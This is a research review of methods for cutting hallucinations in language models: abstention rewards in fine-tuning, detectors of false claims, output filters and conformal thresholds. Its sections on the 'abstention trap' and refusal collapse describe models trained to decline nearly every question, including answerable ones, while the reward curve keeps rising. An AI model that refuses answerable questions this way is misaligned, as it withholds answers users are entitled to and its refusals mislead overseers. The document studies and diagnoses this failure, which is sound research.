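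The paper's headline result is for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with search results in the prompt, where wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Across all four test sets without search, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. The error rate on attempted questions fell from 62% to 40%, so the model had learned to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

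Training on accuracy alone would have produced more right answers. When trained with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for everything else, Llama without search answered every question, getting 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong.

The trained model didn't follow the 50% threshold perfectly. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, it answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% incorrectly without search. About two thirds of its answers were wrong, so it must often have answered when its chance of being right was below 50%.

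### Avoiding too much caution

Gao and colleagues tried the same three-way reward on Natural Questions and found that it could make Llama too cautious. Early in training, the model's group of answers to a question often mixed wrong answers with "I don't know". Every such group pushed the model towards declining, and these groups outnumbered the ones that pushed it towards answering. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon declined everything. All answers in a group then earned the same reward, so no answer was above average and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

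The KARL method makes the reward for declining depend on the other answers in the group. If at least one answer is right, the model can evidently answer the question, so declining gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, declining gets a reward of 1.

KARL also splits training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages the model to attempt an answer. The other half use the new reward, so that the model still declines some questions. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. In a version where the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped declining altogether, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no examples of declining left to reward.

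On Natural Questions, KARL and the alternatives gave these results for Llama:

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| Plain reward for right answers | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 44% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | 38% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28% |

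Gao and colleagues report that KARL reduced hallucinations from 55.3% to 16.7%. Their figure of "38.6%" is the reduction in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 70%. Right answers fell by about 8 percentage points between the first stage and the finished model, although Gao and colleagues say the second stage turns wrong answers into refusals without sacrificing accuracy. The finished model's gain of 4 points over the untrained model therefore comes from the first stage.

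KARL produced 7.8 points more right answers than TruthRL's reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. At least on these questions, KARL is therefore better only for deployers who consider a wrong answer less than 1.5 times as bad as a right one is good.

The rewards explain much of this difference. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question, and each attempt is right with probability p. If the other seven are all attempts, declining earns 1 when they are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Answering therefore pays when

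p > (1 − p)⁷,

which is true for any p above about 20%. (The group size is invented, and the calculation leaves out GRPO's scaling.) So KARL can encourage a model to answer questions that it will usually get wrong, while TruthRL's reward sets the threshold at 50%.

### How training can end in constant refusal

A larger penalty for wrong answers can make a model decline nearly every question, including ones it could answer, instead of making it more selective. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* for rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty.

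In their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions. First, answering every question must lose points on average. Second, the model must decide whether to answer partly from a signal that many questions share, so that what it learns from hard questions spreads to easy ones. Third, the model must be able to decline during training. Gao and colleagues' experiment met at least the first condition, since the untrained Llama got more questions wrong than right.

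Che and colleagues show why the usual safeguard against such extremes, a penalty for moving away from the old model, fails here. If the model answers with probability a, the effects of the reward and the penalty are both proportional to a × (1 − a). This factor falls from 0.25 when a is one half to about 0.001 when a is one in a thousand, so almost nothing pushes the model back towards answering.

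The average reward rises as the model collapses into declining every question, because declining everything earns zero while answering everything earns a negative average reward. A developer who watches only the reward curve would think training was going well.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, in three runs. They held out 500 questions that the model could nearly always answer correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of the model answering one of them fell from nearly 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a second set of runs, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 100%.

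In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The training questions were chosen so that answering all of them would lose points, and the first word of each reply had to be a marker for answering or declining. A model that can decline in its own words might behave differently.

GRPO also makes it harder to train a very cautious model. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight are "I don't know" and the eighth is a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the eighth reply is 0.875 points below the group's average. With a penalty of 9, it is 7.875 points below. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also nine times as large, so the result is −2.65 in both cases. Once the model declines most of the time, a penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls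 from 90% to 50%. TruthRL avoids this problem because its penalty is already 1.

Che and colleagues suggest not letting the model decline during training. It answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the deployer later withholds the answers with low confidence. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence, and α has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model could earn full marks by giving only wrong answers and reporting a confidence of zero.

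With α at 2, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these tests don't show whether the model could state its confidence equally well in words.

### Whether the gains carry over to new topics

Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on either biographies or medical answers, then tested it on the other task. Training on medical answers reduced the error rate in biographies from 22.6% to 20.4%, less than half the reduction from training on biographies. Training on biographies reduced the error rate in medical answers from 38.1% to 36.5%. With 100 test answers, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

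Learning when to decline can also transfer poorly to other datasets. Gao and colleagues tested their models on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions. Llama got 82% of them right before R-Tuning. After R-Tuning on Natural Questions, it declined 88% of them and got only 10% right, although its error rate fell from 18% to 2%. On BioASQ, which has biomedical questions, TruthRL's reward reduced wrong answers from 44% to 4%, but right answers also fell from 56% to 39%. KARL did much better there, with 58% right and 10% wrong.

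The table lists the controlled comparisons, in which researchers tested the same model before and after training. The percentages for long answers are based on claims and the others on questions, so they aren't directly comparable. All the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and a larger model that starts with fewer errors may improve by a different amount.

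| Training | Model and test | Wrong, before → after | Right, before → after | Effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, run by Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 55.3% → 18.4% (−67%) | 38.7% → 24.8% | Right answers on ARC-Challenge: 81.7% → 10.3% |
| Preference pairs, Tian and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B, biographies | 22.6% → 17.9% of claims (−21%) | 21.4 → 20.0 claims per answer | Medical error rate: 38.1% → 36.5% |
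| Preference pairs, Tian and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B, medical answers | 38.1% → 33.3% of claims (−13%) | 9.6 → 11.9 claims per answer | Biography error rate: 22.6% → 20.4% |
| All-or-nothing reward, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, long answers | 61.9% → about 37.6% of claims (−39%) | Nearly the same number of claims | AlpacaEval score: −1.4% |
| All-or-nothing reward, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, short questions | 60.6% → 27.6% (−54%) | Mostly kept when the model had to guess | As above |
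| Reward of 1, 0 or −1, Wei, Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, four test sets without search | 53.1% → 20.5% (−61%) | 32.1% → 31.0% | With search, right answers: 37.7% → 44.4% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1, run by Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 55.3% → 11.5% (−79%) | 38.7% → 34.9% | Right answers on reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard): 64.3% → 53.4% |
| KARL, Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 55.3% → 16.7% (−70%) | 38.7% → 42.7% | Right answers on reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard): 64.3% → 62.5% |

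## How to detect false claims in a model's output and what to do with them

Training lowers a model's error rate but doesn't bring it to zero. After training with KARL, for example, Llama still gave wrong answers to 17% of the test questions. An output filter has to detect the remaining errors before it can delete, rewrite, withhold or flag anything.

To detect false claims, a filter needs a signal that tends to differ between true and false ones. This signal can come from the model's other answers to the same question, the model's internal state, a document, a web search, or a second model.

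### Agreement between repeated samples

A model's answers to the same question usually agree if it has learned the relevant fact, and often differ if it hasn't. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this pattern to detect false claims from the model's text alone. The model writes a passage, then writes 20 more from the same prompt with more randomness. A language model then judges whether each of the 20 supports each sentence of the first passage. A sentence's score is the fraction of the 20 passages judged not to support it, so a sentence that 18 passages fail to support scores 0.9.

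Manakul and colleagues tested the detector on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The detector's score was roughly the percentage of flagged sentences that were inaccurate, averaged over strict and lenient cut-offs. It scored 93.4, while the best method using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Flagging sentences at random would have scored 73.0, the same as the overall percentage of inaccurate sentences.

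A harder task was to find the sentences GPT-3 had entirely made up in passages that were not entirely made up. The detector scored 53.2 on this task, compared with 29.7 for chance. This task is probably closer to what a filter faces today, since newer models get most of a text right.

The method takes a lot of computation. Checking a passage of eight sentences requires generating 20 extra passages and making 160 comparisons. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of extra passages from 20 to four, the correlation between the detector's scores for whole passages and the annotators' scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

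Semantic entropy applies the same idea to short answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times. A second model then sorted the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about France's capital. In the simplest version of the method, the entropy is

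H = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of the answers in each group. Suppose a model answers the question about the Port Ellery museum ten times, and six answers name Helen Marsh, three name someone else and one names a third person. Then

H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree and p is 1, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all ten differ.

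Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.69.

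The sorting step sometimes fails. To a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly treated the difference as uncertainty.

For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

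### Why a repeated falsehood passes

Like Kalai and colleagues' simpler filter, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats, because ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. A misconception learned from the training text doesn't vary like this, and Farquhar has said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes (University of Oxford, 2024).

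Repeated errors also limit how well such a detector can score. Suppose a model always repeats its right answers but also repeats 40% of its wrong ones. A detector that measured agreement perfectly would rank the other 60% of wrong answers below the right ones, but would do no better than chance on the repeated ones. Its AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80.

Fine-tuning can make this worse. In the earlier invented example of RLHF, the entropy would fall from 0.67 to 0.28, even though the answer would be no more likely to be right.

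### Signals inside the model

As a model writes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the token belongs to a made-up name, date, citation or similar detail. The simplest version calculates

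p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. This takes almost no extra computation, and it works while the model is still writing.

To get the labels, the researchers had several open models write long, detailed answers, and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the details with web searches. The probe's score for a detail is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in only one token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". In a second version, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small components added inside the model. These improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a training penalty that keeps its output close to the original.

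The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Long answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The medical result is the most useful for someone deploying a model, because the training data contained no HealthBench prompts. The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, but semantic entropy did much worse on it than on trivia.

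Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a similar learned detector became less accurate on unfamiliar sets of questions. The training data may explain the difference. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 short questions per set, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers in total, many of them long. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC on long answers about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

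Even the best probe misses many errors. When set to wrongly flag 10% of supported details, it caught 72% of the made-up ones in LongFact answers and 71% in medical answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that this isn't reliable enough for real products. The probes also detect made-up details, so they may miss a false link between two real things, such as a sentence that credits a real director with someone else's film.

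Deployers who rent a model usually can't see its hidden states, but they can run its finished answers through an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that this typically lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 compared with a probe on the model that generated the text. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the checking model lacked some of the facts.

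### Comparing each claim with a source

A verifier is a model that takes a document and a claim and predicts whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one with 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. It scores each sentence against each document from 0 to 1 and counts the sentence as supported if any of the scores is above 0.5.

False claims are hard to detect because a sentence can contain several facts, and the evidence for each may be spread over several sentences. In one example, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts that weather is beyond the airlines' control and disputes only that labour problems are, so the summary is wrong even though nearly every word of it appears in the source.

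To teach the verifier to notice such errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another with one missing, so that the second no longer supported the fact. On a benchmark of ten datasets with human labels, the finished verifier was about as accurate as GPT-4 and cost 400 times less to run. The saving matters because checking one short biography fact by fact, with five passages per fact, takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

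A verifier can catch errors that the model repeats. If the museum's current staff list names a new director, the verifier should flag "Helen Marsh" even if the model gives that name every time. But if the list is out of date, the verifier will approve the wrong name. Verifiers also make their own mistakes, as the judge models did with FACTS Grounding's long documents.

Manakul and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal by replacing GPT-3's 20 extra passages with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article. The score for finding entirely made-up sentences rose from 53.2 to 65.3.

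### Searching the web or asking a second model

If the deployer has no suitable document, the filter can search for one. Obeso and colleagues tested their search-based labelling on 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 errors. Claude 4 Sonnet found 729 (81%) of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than a model's own.

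Searching is also slow. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can contain many claims, and each may need several searches and calls to a language model. Searching is therefore better suited to checking a report that isn't needed immediately than a live conversation.

A second model can detect false claims by cross-examining the first and looking for contradictions in its replies. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) describes an earlier method, LM vs LM, that works this way. On question answering, it detected errors better than the answering model's confidence scores did. It can detect a wrong answer only if that answer leads to contradictions, so it could miss a consistent misconception.

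A second model can also judge a claim from its own knowledge. If it was trained on much the same text as the first, it probably shares some of its misconceptions. It can also judge a true claim false because the wording is unfamiliar. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA's average token probabilities to judge GPT-3's sentences, the score was 75.4, barely above the 73.0 for chance. They suggest this is because models differ in style, so one model can assign a low probability to even common words in another's text.

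### Whether the results hold for current models

All of these experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of October 2026. Researchers often test even new detectors on old models, partly because they can read hidden states only in open models. *HalluGuard* (2026), for example, reports results for nine open models, including Llama 2 and GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Detection may be harder on newer models if the decline Obeso and colleagues saw with larger models continues.

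Detectors are also hard to compare across papers. *HalluScan* (2026) reports that most studies cover a single family of models or a single subject, so practitioners can't tell which detector suits their case. *Mycelium* (2026) adds that benchmarks define and measure hallucination too differently for their scores to be comparable. For example, a detector's score can change substantially depending on where annotators mark the start and end of a false passage. The evidence that the probe is better than semantic entropy is therefore Obeso and colleagues' test of both methods on the same answers. Comparing the probe's 0.90 in Obeso and colleagues' tests with semantic entropy's 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests isn't enough to show it.

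*OpenHalDet* (2026) allows more such comparisons by running 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, labels and scoring. A deployer would still have to add examples from its own subject.

### Why a detection score is not an error reduction

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but a deployer needs to know how many false claims still reach the reader. That number depends on the cut-off, which the next section covers, and on what the filter does with the claims it flags. Suppose a model writes 100 false claims and the detector flags 70 of them. The AUROC is the same whatever the filter does next, but 30 false claims reach the reader if it deletes those 70, 65 if it rewrites them and gets half right, and all 100 if it only marks them.

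Advertised accuracy has the same problem. Amazon sells a filter called automated reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The filter turns a company's written rules into formal logic and tests whether a model's answer is consistent with them. Amazon advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy when it released the filter in 2025. That is the company's own best-case figure for how often the filter's verdicts are right, not a 99% reduction in errors. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were false, a filter that approved everything would also be 99% accurate. Customers would need to know what share of false answers the filter catches, and how many correct ones it rejects, on their own rules and questions.

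### Rewriting and deleting

If a filter can find the correct fact, it can rewrite the claim and keep the answer complete. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) does this with web searches. A language model first writes questions about the finished text. If a passage says people's nostrils take turns every 45 minutes, one question is how often they switch. The system searches for each question and picks the most relevant excerpt. The language model then checks whether the passage and the excerpt imply the same answer. If they disagree, it changes as little of the passage as it can, in this case replacing 45 minutes with two hours.

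Gao, Dai and colleagues measured success by the share of sentences that people judged fully supported by the excerpts. For answers that Google's PaLM model wrote to questions from Natural Questions, this rose from 35% to 43%. The share without full support fell from 65% to 57%, a relative reduction of 12%. That share overstates the error rate, because some true statements, such as "Video games require electricity", are too obvious for anyone to have written a page about them. RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, which probably helps explain why the reduction was small. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) uses similar before-and-after measures to compare RARR with later methods.

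Rewriting can also introduce errors. One passage correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on the American network NBC from 1988. The search found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed the network to MeTV. In another passage, RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left in the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

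Chain-of-Verification also rewrites text, but without a search. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its claims, answers them and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and it leaves her off the final list.

This works because models often answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B to list people with a given profession and birthplace. Only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the questions used to check those names.

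The model should answer these questions without seeing its draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. When it wrote and answered the questions in one pass, with the draft in view, its FActScore on biographies rose from 55.9 to 60.8. When it answered each question separately, the score reached 63.7. Adding a step that compared the answers with the draft raised it to 71.4. Yes-or-no questions worked less well. In examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

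The model still relies on its own knowledge, so it can confirm something it learned incorrectly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this risk in specialised fields such as engineering, where answers need detailed and up-to-date information.

A filter can also delete claims, which is easier than correcting them because it doesn't require the right answer, but the user loses whatever was true in the deleted text. Gao, Dai and colleagues compared RARR with an older editor, EFEC, which often cut a passage down to one sentence. One passage said who had headed an Indian pay commission, when it was created and when it reported, and only the last date was wrong. EFEC kept only the year of creation, while RARR corrected the wrong date and kept the rest. EFEC's edits raised the share of supported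 sentences more than RARR's did, but preserved the original meaning in only 16% of passages.

The table gives the results as error rates, calculated from the published scores.

| Method and text | Wrong or unsupported, before → after | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| RARR, PaLM's answers to factual questions | 65% → 57% of sentences (−12%) | Original meaning in 90% of passages |
| RARR, PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 76% → 69% of sentences (−9%) | Original meaning in 93% of passages |
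| RARR, replies by Google's LaMDA chatbot | 87% → 72% of sentences (−17%) | Original meaning in 96% of replies |
| EFEC, PaLM's answers to factual questions | 65% → 52% of sentences (−20%) | Original meaning in 16% of passages |
| Chain-of-Verification, Llama 65B's biographies | 44% → 29% of facts (−35%) | About 9.3 → 8.8 supported facts per biography |
| Chain-of-Verification, Llama 65B's lists of people | 83% → 64% of names (−23%) | 0.59 → 0.38 right names per list |

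Chain-of-Verification did best on biographies, where it roughly halved the number of unsupported facts and removed few supported ones. On lists, it cut wrong names by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but also removed more than a third of the right names. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss "relatively small", though it might matter to a user who wanted names, especially since nearly two thirds of the remaining names were still wrong.

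These drafts contained far more errors than a current model's would. A filter may reduce errors by a very different amount when 3% of a draft's claims are false, because it has fewer errors to fix and many more true claims to damage.

### Withholding and flagging

Withholding an answer protects the user from every error in it, but leaves the user with nothing. Obeso and colleagues tested such a filter on SimpleQA with Llama 3.3 70B. Without the filter, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The filter stopped the model as soon as the probe's score for any token crossed a cut-off, and replaced the answer with "I don't know". Reducing errors meaningfully also meant withholding about half of the right answers.

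Kalai and colleagues' consistency filter for Gemini 3 Pro removed a much smaller share of the right answers, only about a seventh. Because the two tests used different filters and different models, we can't tell which caused the difference. But a model that can answer more of the questions correctly gives a consistency filter more right answers to identify.

Withholding whole answers works badly when they are long. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of true details, as Obeso and colleagues' probe did at the setting above, and its mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to withhold an answer, an answer with 20 details, all true, would have an 88% chance of being withheld. For a report or a summary, the filter therefore has to act on individual claims.

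Flagging keeps the whole text and leaves the decision to the reader, who has to check the flags and may spend much of that time on false alarms. Suppose a report contains 1,000 names, dates and other details, 50 of them false, and a search-based checker performs as Claude 4 Sonnet did on the planted errors. It would flag about 40 of the false details and 150 of the true ones, so about one flag in five would be right. An editor who has to check every detail anyway could start with the flagged ones, but a customer who finds that the first few flags are mistaken may well ignore the rest.

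Showing the evidence can make a flag quicker to check. RARR gives the reader up to five excerpts with the revised text, so someone who saw the MeTV page could recognise that it was about repeats. But none of these experiments tested whether readers catch more errors when a filter flags them. A deployer that relies on flags would have to test this with its own readers, under their usual time pressure at work.

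## How to set a filter's threshold

A detector gives each claim a score, and the deployer decides which scores are bad enough for the filter to act on. A stricter threshold removes more false claims but also more true ones.

### What a filter's mistakes do to the text

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and a filter deletes 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 865 claims, 10 of them false, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%. But the filter also deletes 95 true claims, 70% of everything it removes.

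The deployer then switches to a better model, which makes only 10 false claims in 1,000, and keeps the same filter.

| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims written | 50 | 10 |
| False claims deleted | 40 | 8 |
| True claims deleted | 95 | 99 |
| Share of deleted claims that were true | 70% | 93% |
| Error rate, before → after filtering | 5% → 1.2% | 1% → 0.2% |
| True claims lost per false claim removed | 2.4 | 12.4 |

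The filter cuts the error rate by almost the same percentage for both models (77% and 78%), so its seller could advertise the same figure to both customers. But the second customer loses five times as many true claims for each false one removed, because the second model makes fewer false claims. To match the first customer's loss of 2.4 true claims per false one removed, the filter would have to delete only about 2% of the second model's true claims instead of 10%.

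### Combining fine-tuning with a filter

If the better model is the fine-tuned version of the first, the two methods together have cut false claims from 50 to 2, a reduction of 96%. Fine-tuning left 20% of the errors and the filter left 20% of those, so 4% remain. The gains multiply like this only if the filter catches the same share of errors after fine-tuning as it did before.

A filter may not catch the same share of errors after fine-tuning as it did before. Suppose the filter looks for disagreement between repeated answers. Of the model's original 50 errors, 40 varied between attempts and 10 were misconceptions that the model always repeated. Fine-tuning the model to decline when it is unsure could remove exactly the 40 that varied. The filter would then catch none of the remaining 10 but would still delete true claims, and the reader would get as many false claims as with the filter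 alone. If fine-tuning had instead corrected the misconceptions, the filter would catch a larger share of the remaining errors than before.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) filters the training data instead of the output. Models trained on their own text, filtered using their own internal judgments, were often more factual than models trained on reference text or on model-written text that the reference supported. This doesn't show how much an output filter would add after training. A filter that used the same judgments might add little, because training has already made the model less likely to produce the claims that the filter would remove.

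A deployer can measure the effects of fine-tuning and filtering, separately and together, by running the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without the filter. For each of these four versions, it should count the false claims delivered and the true claims lost.

### Conformal factuality

A deployer can calculate a threshold that gives a chosen share of error-free outputs, instead of trying out different ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit how often a system fails on new ones.

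In the tests, GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into claims. The most promising way to score a claim was to have GPT-4 write five more answers and count how many supported it. The filter then deleted low-scoring claims, and GPT-4 merged the rest into a new answer.

To set the threshold, people label the claims in the answers to n prompts. For each answer, the deployer notes the highest score that any false claim received, because the filter has to delete everything up to that score to make the answer error-free. The deployer then sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

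k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the share of outputs that may contain an error.

With nine labelled prompts and α at 20%, k is 8. If the nine scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 (also invented), the threshold is 0.70, and the filter deletes every claim that scores 0.70 or less. A new prompt has its own highest-scoring false claim. If the new prompt resembles the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of the ten it is no higher than 0.70, so the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee is

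probability that every remaining claim is true ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires the labelled and new prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when someone draws them all at random from the same pool. The guarantee would be just as strong with random scores, but the filter would have to delete far more text than with scores from a good detector.

The guarantee covers whole outputs, so at 80%, one answer in five may still contain a false claim. It also assumes that merging the claims adds no new ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that a language model can fabricate claims again when it repairs the filtered text. The paper proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers instead of filtering them afterwards.

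### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. About a quarter of the biographies were free of errors before filtering. Raising that share to 80% meant deleting about half the claims. A biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a political activist from Bessarabia, shrank to little more than who he was and the years of his birth and death.

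*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. With a 90% guarantee, the same kind of score kept only 24% of the claims on average, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

They also let the guarantee vary from prompt to prompt, aiming to keep at least 70% of each answer. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed keeping almost all of it.

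| Text | Outputs without a false claim, after filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's biographies | 80% | About half |
| GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions | About 90%, up from about 75% | About three quarters |
| GPT-4's maths solutions | About 90%, up from about 75% | About 90% |
| GPT-3.5's medical answers, one score | 90% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5's medical answers, learned score | 90% | 39% |
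| GPT-3.5's medical answers, guarantee varies by prompt | 50–85% | At least 70% in most cases |

With the varying guarantee, the deployer knows how far to trust each of the longer answers, though the answers are no safer. In Cherian and colleagues' tests, the stated probabilities closely matched how often the answers were error-free. Their labels are less reliable than Mohri and Hashimoto's, though, because GPT-3.5 judged the claims against reference answers, some of them written by a language model.

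Two 2026 papers extend the method. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* shows that it also covers multiple-choice questions, where the guarantee is that the right option is kept. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* applies it to step-by-step reasoning.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee is an average over prompts. If 80% of a deployer's prompts are about famous people and 20% are about obscure ones, 80% of all answers could be error-free even if the rate is 90% for famous people and only 40% for obscure ones. Cherian and colleagues found this kind of gap when they applied a single threshold to GPT-3.5's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. The filtered biographies were substantially less reliable for people who probably appear less in the training text.

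Their remedy is to let the threshold depend on features of the prompt, such as how many people view the subject's page. The filter then deletes more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones, and the guarantee holds for each group. In the main tests, however, they allowed up to three false claims per biography because the scores were so poor on biographies. The deployer must also choose the groups in advance. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) covers overlapping groups, such as those defined by sex and other demographic attributes.

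The guarantee also depends on which prompts are in the labelled set. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of error-free outputs averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. At a target of 80%, a deployer would need about 400 labelled prompts to reduce the variation caused by the labelled set to 2 points.

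The guarantee can fail when the model changes. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled claims, which GPT-4 had written, and used them to filter the output of small open models. The share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on maths problems. This is another reason to reset the threshold after fine-tuning, using newly labelled answers.

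Plausible errors cause a similar problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with false ones that a language model rated as ones it might generate. The share of error-free outputs dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough such claims to the labelled set restored the share, but made the threshold so strict that the filter left many more outputs empty.

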